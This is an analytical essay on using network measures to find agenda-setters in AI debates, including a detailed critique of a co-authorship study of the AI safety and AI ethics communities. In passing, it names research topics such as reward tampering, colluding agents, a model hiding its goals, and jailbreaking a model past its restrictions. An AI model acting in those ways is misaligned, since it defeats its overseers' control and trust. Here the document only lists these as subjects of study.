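# Identifying Agenda-Setting Actors in AI Safety Debates Through Network Structure

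## Agenda-setting and the measures used to look for it

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions other people discuss and treat as important. It differs from influence over what they conclude. For example, a newspaper can get a city arguing about crime without changing anyone's opinion on sentencing. The idea comes from research on news and elections, and political scientists have since applied it to campaigning organisations.

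Network analysis starts from a list of people, organisations or papers and a record of the relations between them, such as who wrote with whom, or who cited, followed or funded whom. An analyst can use that record alone to compute who is near the centre and which groups are linked mainly among themselves. Several teams have mapped the AI safety debate this way. The central names on these maps may be the people who decide what the debate is about, but that claim needs an argument, because being central in a network is not the same as having power over an agenda.

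The debate involves two research communities in particular. AI safety focuses on catastrophic risk and the control of advanced systems, including whether people could still correct or switch off a system more capable than they are. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. Some people work on both, but each community has its own view of which problems are most urgent. Legislators have limited time for AI, so part of the dispute between the communities is about which problems should be on the agenda.

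### Agenda-setting since 1972

The founding study of agenda-setting, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), surveyed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were undecided about the 1968 presidential election. Its hypothesis came from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected political news from the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political coverage. They sorted the answers and stories into 15 categories and compared how much emphasis voters and the media gave to each. The correlation was +.967 for major news items and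 +.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

They also used the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate to test a rival idea, that people mostly notice news about their own side. If that were true, these voters' lists should have matched the news about their own party best. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the lists agreed more closely with the news as a whole.

McCombs and Shaw conceded that correlations could not prove agenda-setting. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been giving readers what they wanted. They replied that few voters ever see a campaign firsthand, and that journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy. This reply is fair for an election in 1968 but much weaker for a research community, whose members see the events themselves and write a good part of what the others read.

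*An Expanded Perspective on Agenda-Setting Effects* (Guo, Vu and McCombs, 2012) notes that the original correlation of +0.967 was based on five issues. It cites a later meta-analysis that found a mean correlation of +0.53, which is much weaker but still substantial.

Agenda-setting theory needed evidence about cause. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, thought that Cohen's phrase considerably overstated the evidence. They suspected that the evidence was weak because studies had used a single snapshot to measure a process that unfolds over time. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch recordings of the evening news with old stories secretly spliced in. Thirteen people saw four stories, eighteen minutes in all, about weaknesses in US defence, and fifteen saw none. The first group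 ranked defence sixth of eight national problems at the start of the week and second at the end, while its rank in the other group stayed about the same. A second experiment found the same kind of effect for defence and pollution, but not for inflation, which participants had already rated at 18.5 out of 20 before watching.

Decades later, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a randomised experiment on news coverage outside the laboratory and counted what people then posted on Twitter. Discussion in each broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a day's normal volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. This is decent evidence that news outlets influence what the general public discusses. An analyst with a map of AI researchers usually has no comparable evidence, only a single snapshot that records ties between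 people but not the topics that spread through them.

Researchers have also widened what counts as an agenda. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a shift from issues to the attributes of issues, which brings the theory close to the study of framing. Applied to AI, this means studying whether people talk about it in terms of jobs or extinction, as well as whether they talk about it at all. Guo and colleagues add a further level, at which the news makes people connect one thing with another. To test this, they counted how often pairs of ten attributes of political candidates, such as leadership and experience, appeared together in an Austin newspaper and in the descriptions that local adults gave to interviewers. They call this a network model, which can mislead because the nodes are ideas in people's heads, not actors. An idea is central in such a network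 if it comes to mind along with many others, but its centrality does not show who put it there.

Popularity is easy to mistake for agenda-setting. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, the computer scientist Kleinberg described a version of this problem, which he met in the 1990s when he tried to rank web pages by incoming links. For the query "java", the most-linked pages in his collection included two good sources on the programming language, along with advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. He called the unrelated pages "universally popular" because they collect links whatever the topic. A celebrity with ten million followers who posts about AI once may likewise rank highly without setting the agenda.

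Agenda-setting also differs from persuasion. Someone who finds a warning about AI takeover absurd and writes three essays against it has not been persuaded. But the warning's author has still set an agenda, because the critic now treats takeover as a question worth arguing about.

Expertise doesn't guarantee influence over the agenda either. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been raising concern about fully autonomous weapons since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored its calls for a ban. That changed in 2012, when Human Rights Watch, a much better-known organisation, took up the issue. In April 2013, a group of organisations launched a campaign for a ban outside Parliament in London.

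In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Carpenter (2011) had already proposed an explanation for cases like this, citing autonomous weapons as an issue that campaigners were neglecting. Carpenter argued that the best-connected organisations in an advocacy network act as gatekeepers, and that what gets onto the agenda depends heavily on their choices. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) followed this up through focus groups with practitioners, who appealed most consistently to features of the issue itself and to relations within the network when judging particular candidate issues.

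The Human Rights Watch case is about the best reason to look for agenda-setters with network measures, but the reasoning depends on the central actor being a gatekeeper. Human Rights Watch is one because its staff decide which campaigns to join, while a person with many co-authors may not be. Human Rights Watch also has money and a famous name, and a single case can't separate their effects from the effect of its position in the network.

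### Who is central among seven people

Suppose a network has seven people, A to G. A, B and C have all worked with one another, and so have D, E and F. G has worked with C and D, and there are no other working relations. Each person is a node and each working relation is a tie, so the network has seven nodes and eight ties. They form two triangles linked only through G. A, B, C and G belong to one camp, say AI safety, and D, E and F belong to the other, AI ethics.

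| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (top score = 1) | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, F | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| C, D | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| G | 2 | 9 | 0.85 | 0 |

Degree is the number of ties a node has. C and D have the most, with three each, and everyone else has two. A node with far more ties than most is a hub in the everyday sense, but a network of seven people is too small to have one. Where ties have a direction, as when one account follows another, analysts count incoming ties separately as in-degree, which the *Supplementary Glossary of Social Network Analysis Terms and Concepts* describes as a user's popularity. Anyone who uses degree to measure influence assumes that influence works by direct contact, that it stops after one step, and that all contacts count equally.

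Betweenness is a count of how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

$$C_B(i)=\sum_{j<k}\frac{g_{jk}(i)}{g_{jk}}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between $j$ and $k$, and $g_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. Each pair in the example has only one shortest path, so the sum counts the pairs whose path passes through $i$. Every path from A, B or C to D, E or F runs through G, so G scores 3 × 3 = 9. C lies between A and B on one side and G, D, E and F on the other, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8, and D also scores 8 by symmetry. The other four people score zero.

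So G ranks first, even though no node has fewer ties. The web page *Betweenness Centrality* describes this kind of node, which sits on the edge of two groups and is well connected in neither, and gives its usual name, a broker. The argument that brokers have power is that others depend on them. If my request can reach the chancellor only through you, I depend on you, and LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* adds that a second channel would make me less dependent.

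A missing tie can greatly change the betweenness of an actor it doesn't involve. Suppose B and E had also worked together, but the analyst's data missed it. Adding that tie lowers G's betweenness from 9 to 2 and moves G from first place to fifth, behind B and E with 4 each and C and D with 2.5 each. Degree changes much less. B and E go from two ties to three, and every other actor's degree stays the same.

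Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argued that centrality measures, or at least the popular interpretations of them, implicitly assume that things move through a network in particular ways. He classified traffic by its route, which may be the shortest one or a less direct one, and by how it spreads: something can move from one person to the next, be copied to one person at a time, or be copied to everyone at once. Shortest-path betweenness suits a parcel, which is in one place at a time and takes the quickest route. An idea about AI risk spreads differently, because G can pass it on and still have it, and C can post it where all the others will read it.

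Several variants relax the assumption about routes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) defines flow betweenness as the total amount that passes through a node when as much as possible is sent between each pair of other nodes. If every tie can carry one unit, C gains a unit because A can reach B through C as well as directly. D gains one in the same way, so C, D and G all score 9 and G no longer leads. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* objects that even this version requires information to find an ideal route. Under its alternative, where messages wander at random, G leads again by 9 to about 8.3. These results can be checked by hand for seven people, but in a network of thousands the choice of variant can reorder the top of the list and few readers would notice.

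Closeness, a related measure, is based on a node's average distance from all the others. G also has the highest closeness, needing ten steps in total to reach the other six nodes, compared with eleven for C and fifteen for A. *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency* reports that the sociologist Linton Freeman interpreted degree as activity, closeness as independence, and betweenness as control. Control comes nearest to agenda-setting, but it is mainly a power to block or delay. G might decide which of C's ideas reach D without contributing any ideas.

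Eigenvector centrality brings in the quality of a node's connections. Kleinberg (1999), in *Hubs, Authorities, and Communities*, explains the intuition with two obscure journals that have about the same number of citations. If one of them gets many of its citations from *Science* and *Nature*, it deserves the higher rank. A node is important if important nodes connect to it. That's circular, but harmlessly so, because one can solve for all the scores at once:

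$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

The entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant (the largest eigenvalue of the table of ties, about 2.34 in the example). In practice, one gives everybody a score of 1, replaces each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescales, and repeats until the scores stop changing. C and D share the highest score. G and A have two ties each, but G gets 0.85 of the highest score and A gets 0.74, because both of G's neighbours are well connected and only one of A's is. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, is a related measure for networks whose ties have a direction.

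Treating this score as a measure of influence assumes that prominence passes from one person to another, so that a prominent person's words spread further than the same words from an obscure one. This is often true, but people who mostly cite each other can also raise one another's scores, and the calculation is the same whether they lead their field or merely agree a lot.

Kleinberg noticed a pattern that this circular definition handles badly. The home pages of the big search engines of the day were all prominent but never linked to each other, because they were competitors. Many guides and resource lists, often written by fairly anonymous people, linked to all of them. He called the prominent sources authorities and the lists hubs, and gave each page two scores. In each round, a page's authority score becomes the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score becomes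 the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to.

A hub in this sense is a page that points to good sources. It may have no incoming links at all, so it can be nearly the opposite of a hub in the everyday sense. For example, the seven people could instead be seven websites, where A and B link to C, E and F link to D, and G has a reading list that links to both C and D. C and D then have equal authority scores. G has a hub score twice as high as that of A, B, E or F, but its authority score and in-degree are both zero. Even so, G's reading list may well determine what a newcomer reads first, which is a fair description of setting an agenda.

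### How far the camps keep apart

Centrality scores belong to individuals. To find out whether there is one debate or two, analysts look at how ties bunch together.

The clustering coefficient is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that have a tie with each other. With $k$ neighbours and $e$ ties among them it is

$$c=\frac{2e}{k(k-1)}$$

A's two neighbours, B and C, have worked together, so A scores 1. C has three neighbours, who form three pairs. Only one pair, A and B, has worked together, so C scores 1/3. G's neighbours, C and D, have not worked together, so G scores 0. A high score suggests a closed circle in which a person hears the same argument from several people and seldom hears a new one. The coefficient can't test the psychological assumption that such repetition makes people take a question more seriously.

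Homophily is the tendency of nodes to connect with others of the same kind. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which studies the divide between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, measures homophily as the share of ties that join authors of the same category. In the example, seven of the eight ties stay within a camp and only G–D crosses, so homophily is 87.5%.

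The 87.5% figure needs to be compared with what chance would produce, because people with no preference would still work with their own camp some of the time. A null model provides that comparison. It is a randomised version of the network that shows what value a measure would take by chance. The simplest one here keeps the ties and shuffles the camp labels. With four people in one camp and three in the other, 9 of the 21 possible pairs are within a camp, so on average 42.9% of ties would fall within a camp. The observed figure is about twice that.

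The null model also shows how likely the result is by chance. There are 35 ways to choose which four people belong to the first camp, and two of them leave at least seven ties within the camps. A shuffle therefore produces a share of at least 87.5% nearly 6% of the time, so in a network this small, the result is only weak evidence of any preference. The same percentage across thousands of ties would be much stronger evidence.

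Assortativity builds the correction for chance into the measure itself. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

$$r=\frac{W-Q}{1-Q},\qquad Q=\sum_i a_i^2$$

where $W$ is the share of ties that join two nodes of the same type, $a_i$ is the share of tie-ends that attach to type $i$, and $Q$ is the share of ties that random mixing would keep within types (this is the form for ties without a direction). Zero means no preference and 1 means that every tie stays within a group. Eight ties have sixteen ends. Nine belong to A, B, C and G, and seven to D, E and F. Random mixing would therefore keep (9/16)² + (7/16)² = 50.8% of ties inside the camps, and

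$$r=\frac{0.875-0.508}{1-0.508}\approx 0.75$$

The baseline has moved from 42.9% to 50.8% because this null model accounts for how many ties each camp has as well as how many people. Neither baseline is wrong, but a paper that reports "twice what chance would give" should state which null model it used.

For comparison, Newman found an $r$ of 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in a San Francisco survey, where people chose partners from their own group far more often than chance would predict. He estimates the error by leaving out one tie at a time and measuring how much $r$ changes, which gives about 0.014 for the San Francisco figure. The same procedure gives 0.28 for the seven people. Most of that error comes from the G–D tie, because without it the camps would have no contact and $r$ would be exactly 1.

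These results take the camps as given, but the analyst had to decide that G belongs to AI safety. Moving G to AI ethics changes nothing, because the network is symmetrical. If G counts as a third camp of one, homophily falls to 75% and assortativity to 0.58. The broker's label matters most, and it is also the hardest to assign because a broker has ties to both camps.

Community detection instead derives the groups from the ties. A program searches for a division with many ties inside the groups and few between them. A common score for a division is modularity, the numerator of Newman's fraction, which is the share of ties inside the groups minus the share that random mixing would put there. Modularity is 0.367 whether G is grouped with A, B and C or with D, E and F, and 0.352 if G forms its own group. The program has no real basis for placing G anywhere, but it will still assign G to a group,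 and a coloured map would show G as an ordinary member of one side.

The groups matter when identifying agenda-setters because an agenda may belong to only one of them. C could decide what A and B work on for years while E and F have never heard of C. If two groups are that separate, a single ranking combines influence over different agendas, and members of the larger or better-recorded group will tend to rank highest.

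## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* provides the main evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately. Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University released the paper in December 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the final version in its 2026 conference proceedings.

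Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author ties stay within either the safety or the ethics community. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide is "a structural reality with measurable consequences".

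The data suggest that researchers tend to specialise in either AI safety or AI ethics. But the headline numbers make the gap look wider than the data can support, and most of the reasons are visible in the paper's tables.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four venues cover machine learning, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety: AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning). They left out preprints, where much safety research appears.

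They then drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept any paper that matched at least one. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "existential risk", but also "interpretability", "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "hate speech", "copyright" and "transparency". On 225 hand-labeled papers, the keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The false positive rates were 41.3% and 56%, too high for the keywords to be useful as the only filter.

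So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each of the 11,831 remaining papers and decide whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers. To check the model, two people judged 120 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of .925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure looks like plain agreement. The model was much stricter with some venues than with others, dropping 11 of 613 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and about two-thirds of those from the natural language processing venues.

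The second filter removes irrelevant papers, but the labels still come from the keywords. Each paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". The prompt also asked the language model to name each paper's category, which would have been a more natural label, but the scores don't use it.

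By this rule, 2,874 papers are pure safety, 2,959 are pure ethics and 609 are mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers combined. Of the 20,690 authors, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 with at least two papers: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

More than half of the authors in the network are therefore mixed, which fits poorly with the study's premise of two isolated communities. But this is weak evidence of integration, because a single incidental word can make an author mixed. For example, a researcher who writes about hate speech and mentions "validation" in an abstract matches both lists.

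### The top 1% of authors, with and without a divide

To find out who connects the two communities, Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by degree. For the top 1%, about 46 people, they computed the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the group, a form of group betweenness. They did the same for the top 5% and repeated the analysis after removing the authors with the most ties.

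They compared the results with two null models. One shuffles the labels, as in the seven-person example. The other rewires the ties at random but keeps each author's number of ties the same.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, observed | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, ties rewired | Top 5%, observed | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
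| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels still leaves the top 1% of people carrying 52.9% of the paths, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people with many co-authors lie between almost everybody else. Only the remaining 5.1 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, relate to the divide between safety and ethics.

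The more striking gap, between 58.0% and the rewired network's 38.3%, relies on a poor comparison for co-authorship. A paper with ten authors creates 45 ties at once, one for each pair, and random rewiring breaks up these tight groups. *The role of bipartite structure in R&D collaboration networks* (2019) rejects this procedure as misleading for that reason and recommends randomising the two-mode network first (here, the one that ties authors to papers), then deriving the ties between people. *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) shows that in some real datasets, converting two-mode data into ties between people accounts for much of the clustering. Some of the gap may therefore exist just because people write papers in teams.

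The removal test has had the most dramatic reading. Roytburg and Miller write of "extreme fragility", because the top-1% figure falls to 0.0% after 100 removals. A commentator, bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, took this to mean that all connectivity between the communities drops to zero. But the figure is also 0.0% in both null models. And the top 5% still carry 81.8% of the paths at that point, so there must be paths for them to carry. An exact zero is what one would get from fixing the top 1% at the start and then deleting all of them. (The 13.2% left after 50 removals suggests that the ranking used for deletion was slightly different, since 50 is already more than 1% of the authors.)

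The paper also claims that the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models". For the top 5%, the table shows the opposite. After 200 removals, the observed figure has fallen by 37 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. Even a faster drop would not by itself show fragility, because the share of paths that run through the top authors measures concentration. It could fall because the paths had spread out over more people, which would make the network less fragile. A proper test of fragility would count how many safety-ethics pairs still had any path between them after the removals, and neither version of the paper tabulates that.

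The abstract makes a related error, repeated in the published version, by attributing more than 85% of the bridging connections to "just 5% of papers". The table ranks authors, not papers, and the top 5% of authors account for 88.1% of those connections. Finding that a few papers join two fields would be different from finding that a couple of hundred well-connected people do. "More than 85%" would also be true of two communities chosen at random, since the shuffled network gives 86.4%.

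### How many steps apart

The third headline result concerns distance. Two co-authors are one step apart, two people with a co-author in common are two steps apart, and so on. An appendix to the December version gives the share of pairs within three, five and seven steps:

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
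| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, safety-ethics pairs are the least connected, as one would expect from two separate communities. But a random ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-group figure at five steps, 16.9%, with the average of the two within-group figures, 19.3%. Averaging obscures how loosely ethics authors are connected among themselves. At seven steps, the gap between the cross-group figure and this average is one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

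The published version keeps the comparison between 16.9% and 21.5% but leaves out the appendix, so its readers can't see any of this.

The expected figure of 21.5% is hard to reproduce. Shuffling the labels while keeping the ties fixed turns a safety-ethics pair into a random pair of labelled authors, so the expected figure should be the average over all three kinds of pair (safety-safety, ethics-ethics and safety-ethics), weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. With 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors, that average is about 18.6%, and the shortfall would be 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

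The shuffle may have given safety and ethics labels to mixed authors too. Mixed authors probably have more papers and more ties than the others, because each extra paper is another chance to match both lists. If so, part of the shortfall reflects how well connected they are and has little to do with distance between the communities. The analysis could instead have sorted everyone, including the mixed authors, into two camps. This is less likely, because about 83% of them would then have to be in the safety camp for the average to reach 21.5%, whereas safety authors make up 55% of the pure ones.

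### Labels that depend on the collaboration

A more serious problem with the 83.1% homophily figure is that its definitions rule out co-authorship between pure safety and pure ethics authors, whatever researchers actually do. An author is pure safety only if none of their papers matches an ethics keyword, and pure ethics only if none matches a safety keyword. A paper written by one of each would therefore match no keywords from either set, and papers with no matches were left out of the data.

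Yet 16.9% of the ties cross between the communities. (The five-step figure is the same by coincidence.) These ties must involve authors whom the keywords classify as mixed, and the three homophily figures give a clue to how the study treats them. The paper reports homophily of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Both are lower than the overall 83.1% because a tie between the communities counts once in the total, but counts against each community when the two are measured separately.

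Suppose 100 ties cross. For safety to score 73.5%, there must be 277 ties inside safety, because 277/377 = 73.5%. For ethics to score 68.2%, there must be 214 inside ethics. The overall share is then

$$\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}=83.1\%$$

This matches the reported figure, and the same calculation reproduces every other row of the paper's homophily table to within rounding. The calculation works only if every counted tie is safety-safety, ethics-ethics or safety-ethics, so the study must have put at least some mixed authors into one camp or the other, perhaps according to which list they matched more often. Neither the December text nor the published one explains how it assigned them.

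The rule for handling mixed authors matters a great deal because they make up 51% of the network. Leaving them out would give 100% homophily by definition. Treating them as a third group could give a much lower figure, just as the broker's label changed the result in the seven-person example. The paper also misdescribes its result when it says that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", because most people in the network aren't exclusively focused on either by the paper's own labels.

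Even with a clear rule, co-authors would share part of the evidence for their labels. Imagine that every author has two papers, that half of all papers are about safety, and that researchers choose their partners and topics by tossing coins. A majority of papers decides an author's label, and another coin toss settles any draw. Take two people who have written one safety paper together. Each of them has a 3/4 chance of ending up with a safety label, so their labels match with probability

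$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2=62.5\%$$

Nobody in this example has any preference, but homophily is 62.5%. A test that shuffles labels would compare this with 50%, and with thousands of ties the difference would be highly significant. Homophily falls as authors write more papers, to about 57% with five papers each.

This could also help explain why homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties. They attribute the rise to the loss of people who bridge the two communities, which may be right. But authors with many ties usually have many papers, so removing them leaves people whose labels depend more heavily on each shared paper, which would also raise homophily.

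Statisticians call this kind of mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to define the groups and then to test for a difference between them. Studies of race or gender in co-authorship don't have this problem, because writing a paper with somebody doesn't change a researcher's race or gender. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), for instance, uses much the same method as *Mind the Gap!*, shuffling labels over a fixed network of computer scientists, and finds strong racial homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. In *Mind the Gap!*, however, co-authoring a paper can change whether a keyword count places a researcher in AI safety.

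The choice of keywords adds a further difficulty. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and described their definitions as their main design decision. They put robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a class separate from both safety and ethics, whereas *Mind the Gap!* uses "AI robustness" and "explainability" as safety keywords. A specialist in explaining medical image classifiers could therefore count as a safety researcher in *Mind the Gap!* but belong to neither community in *Whose Safety?*. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to drawing the line, and argues that the best conception of the discipline has no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks.

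### A fairer test

*Mind the Gap!* already contains one comparison that avoids the worst of the circularity. Its second network links papers that share an author. Each paper's label comes from its own text, so the shared author doesn't affect it. Homophily in this network is 71.2% overall, 61.6% for ethics and 46.5% for safety, so more than half of the ties involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper.

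These figures give an assortativity, which corrects for chance, of about 0.66 for the authors and 0.40 for the papers. The first is close to Newman's 0.62 for race among couples in San Francisco, while the second indicates a clear but much weaker tendency to connect within the same group. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few people who work in both fields and make the literature look more integrated than the researchers are. The labels are at least as good an explanation. The paper network also has problems. A single author with twenty papers creates 190 ties in it, and Roytburg and Miller don't say what they did with the 609 mixed papers.

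In a better test for people, the analyst would label both authors in each tie using only work they did not write together, then record whether the labels match. In the coin-tossing example this gives 50%, as it should. If the real figure stayed near 83%, the original claim would stand. If it fell most of the way to the chance level, the labeling method had produced most of the result. The drawback is that people who publish only with each other would drop out, because they have no other work to label them by. With an entry requirement of just two papers, there could be many of them.

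The null model also needs work. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) keeps the papers, the number of authors on each one and the size of each field, and shuffles who wrote what. An AI version would also hold the conference and year fixed. Conferences matter because about a third of the 6,442 papers come from natural language processing venues. A language specialist who studies gender bias in chatbots will mostly write with other language specialists, who may also study bias, even without avoiding anyone in AI safety. After each shuffle, the analyst would have to relabel every author based on their new set of papers, so that the comparison contains the same circularity as the real data. The gender study didn't need this step.

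Shuffling authors among whole papers would also address the outsized weight of large teams. *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (2021) shows that groups of more than two need their own baseline, because under some seemingly natural measures, group homophily would require patterns that are impossible whatever people prefer.

One could also label researchers by their 2020–2022 papers and then look at who co-authored papers in 2023–2025. The labels can't depend on the later collaborations, so this would cleanly test whether people with different backgrounds go on to work together. It would miss newcomers, which is a particular drawback in such a young field.

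None of these tests would show that the communities avoid each other. Somebody who only writes about fairness will only have co-authors on fairness papers, so high homophily by topic is mostly a sign that individuals specialise. Finding social distance beyond that would require looking at people who work on the same problem but don't work together.

### Overlapping problems, separate people

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of the AI safety and AI ethics literatures. It covers 3,555 papers, or 3,550 in the March 2026 version. The ethics papers are everything AIES and FAccT have published since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference of its own, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, extended with papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers.

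They listed the risks that each field studies, about 60 per field. One of the two then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories from the two lists. The fields overlap when a paper from one gets a category from the other's list.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque data and malicious use. The fields also share methods, above all for learning what people value and for explaining what a model does. But ethics accounts for almost all the work on appealing against automated decisions, collecting data without consent and managing workers by algorithm, while safety accounts for almost all the work on self-improving systems, colluding agents and tampering with reward signals. Ethics researchers also often involve the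 people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

Even when they study the same topic, ethics and safety researchers often have different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that somebody can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. In work on benchmarks, ethics researchers focus on fair outcomes, and safety researchers focus on misuse and uncontrollable capabilities.

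This evidence is useful but not very strong. A single annotator assigned the categories, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. The labels are fairly independent of a paper's wording, unlike keywords, but they depend on where it was published. If a safety researcher publishes a paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) at AIES, it counts as ethics research on a safety problem. The safety half also defines the field broadly. It uses the earlier collection from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with current systems and argued for an inclusive definition. A narrower definition, limited to catastrophic risks, would presumably have produced less overlap.

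Silva and Oduro use a narrower measure and find that only 11% of the safety papers they studied mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The two fields could still be working on the same problems, since two papers can both be about interpretability while only one mentions a person who was refused a loan.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that the texts of the two fields are becoming more similar each year, mainly because safety papers are moving closer to the average ethics paper. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists align. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Both fields may also be writing about language models now, which would raise the similarity without any exchange of ideas.

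Their most recent analysis points the other way. They had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. It classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 59 as serious attempts at bridging. The label is a bit misleading, because they define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field. A researcher writing a technical paper on the inner workings of a model may have no view on AI ethics and no reason to bring it up.

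Researchers can work separately on overlapping topics. For example, one group might study how a bank's model could explain its refusals to applicants, while another studies how to detect a model that hides its goals. Both groups might use the same technique to interpret a neural network's internal features, yet belong to different departments, submit to different conferences and have different funders. A comparison of their abstracts would correctly show a strong overlap, and a co-authorship network would correctly show no tie.

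This example also suggests a way to test for a real social divide. An analyst could take only the papers on a shared topic, such as interpretability, label each author as a safety or ethics researcher based on their other work, and check whether the two groups write together less often than chance would predict. Different interests couldn't explain such a shortfall.

The overlap matters for agenda-setting because researchers can influence what the other community studies without co-authoring papers with its members. If a safety researcher reads a FAccT paper on flawed benchmarks and spends the next two years on the subject, the FAccT author has influenced the safety community's agenda, but the co-authorship network does not show this. Roytburg and Miller accept this limit and describe their results as a measure of social and institutional separation, which may exist alongside plenty of intellectual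 exchange. A shared topic does not prove influence either. Both communities could have started work on jailbreaking when chatbots became popular because they saw the same products fail.

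## Who connects the authors of 200 leading AI safety papers

Co-authorship can also show who links people within AI safety, where universities, companies and non-profits all produce research. In 2026, Anna Thieser and another social science doctoral student mapped these links using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They published the work as *What holds AI safety together?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

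Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. The students say a small group of people with several affiliations holds it together. Universities were more central than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the companies with the most papers. The students concluded that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with institutions exchanging knowledge, money and computing power but keeping their independence. The figures are provisional, since the students asked readers to check the list of papers and promised a follow-up with updated maps.

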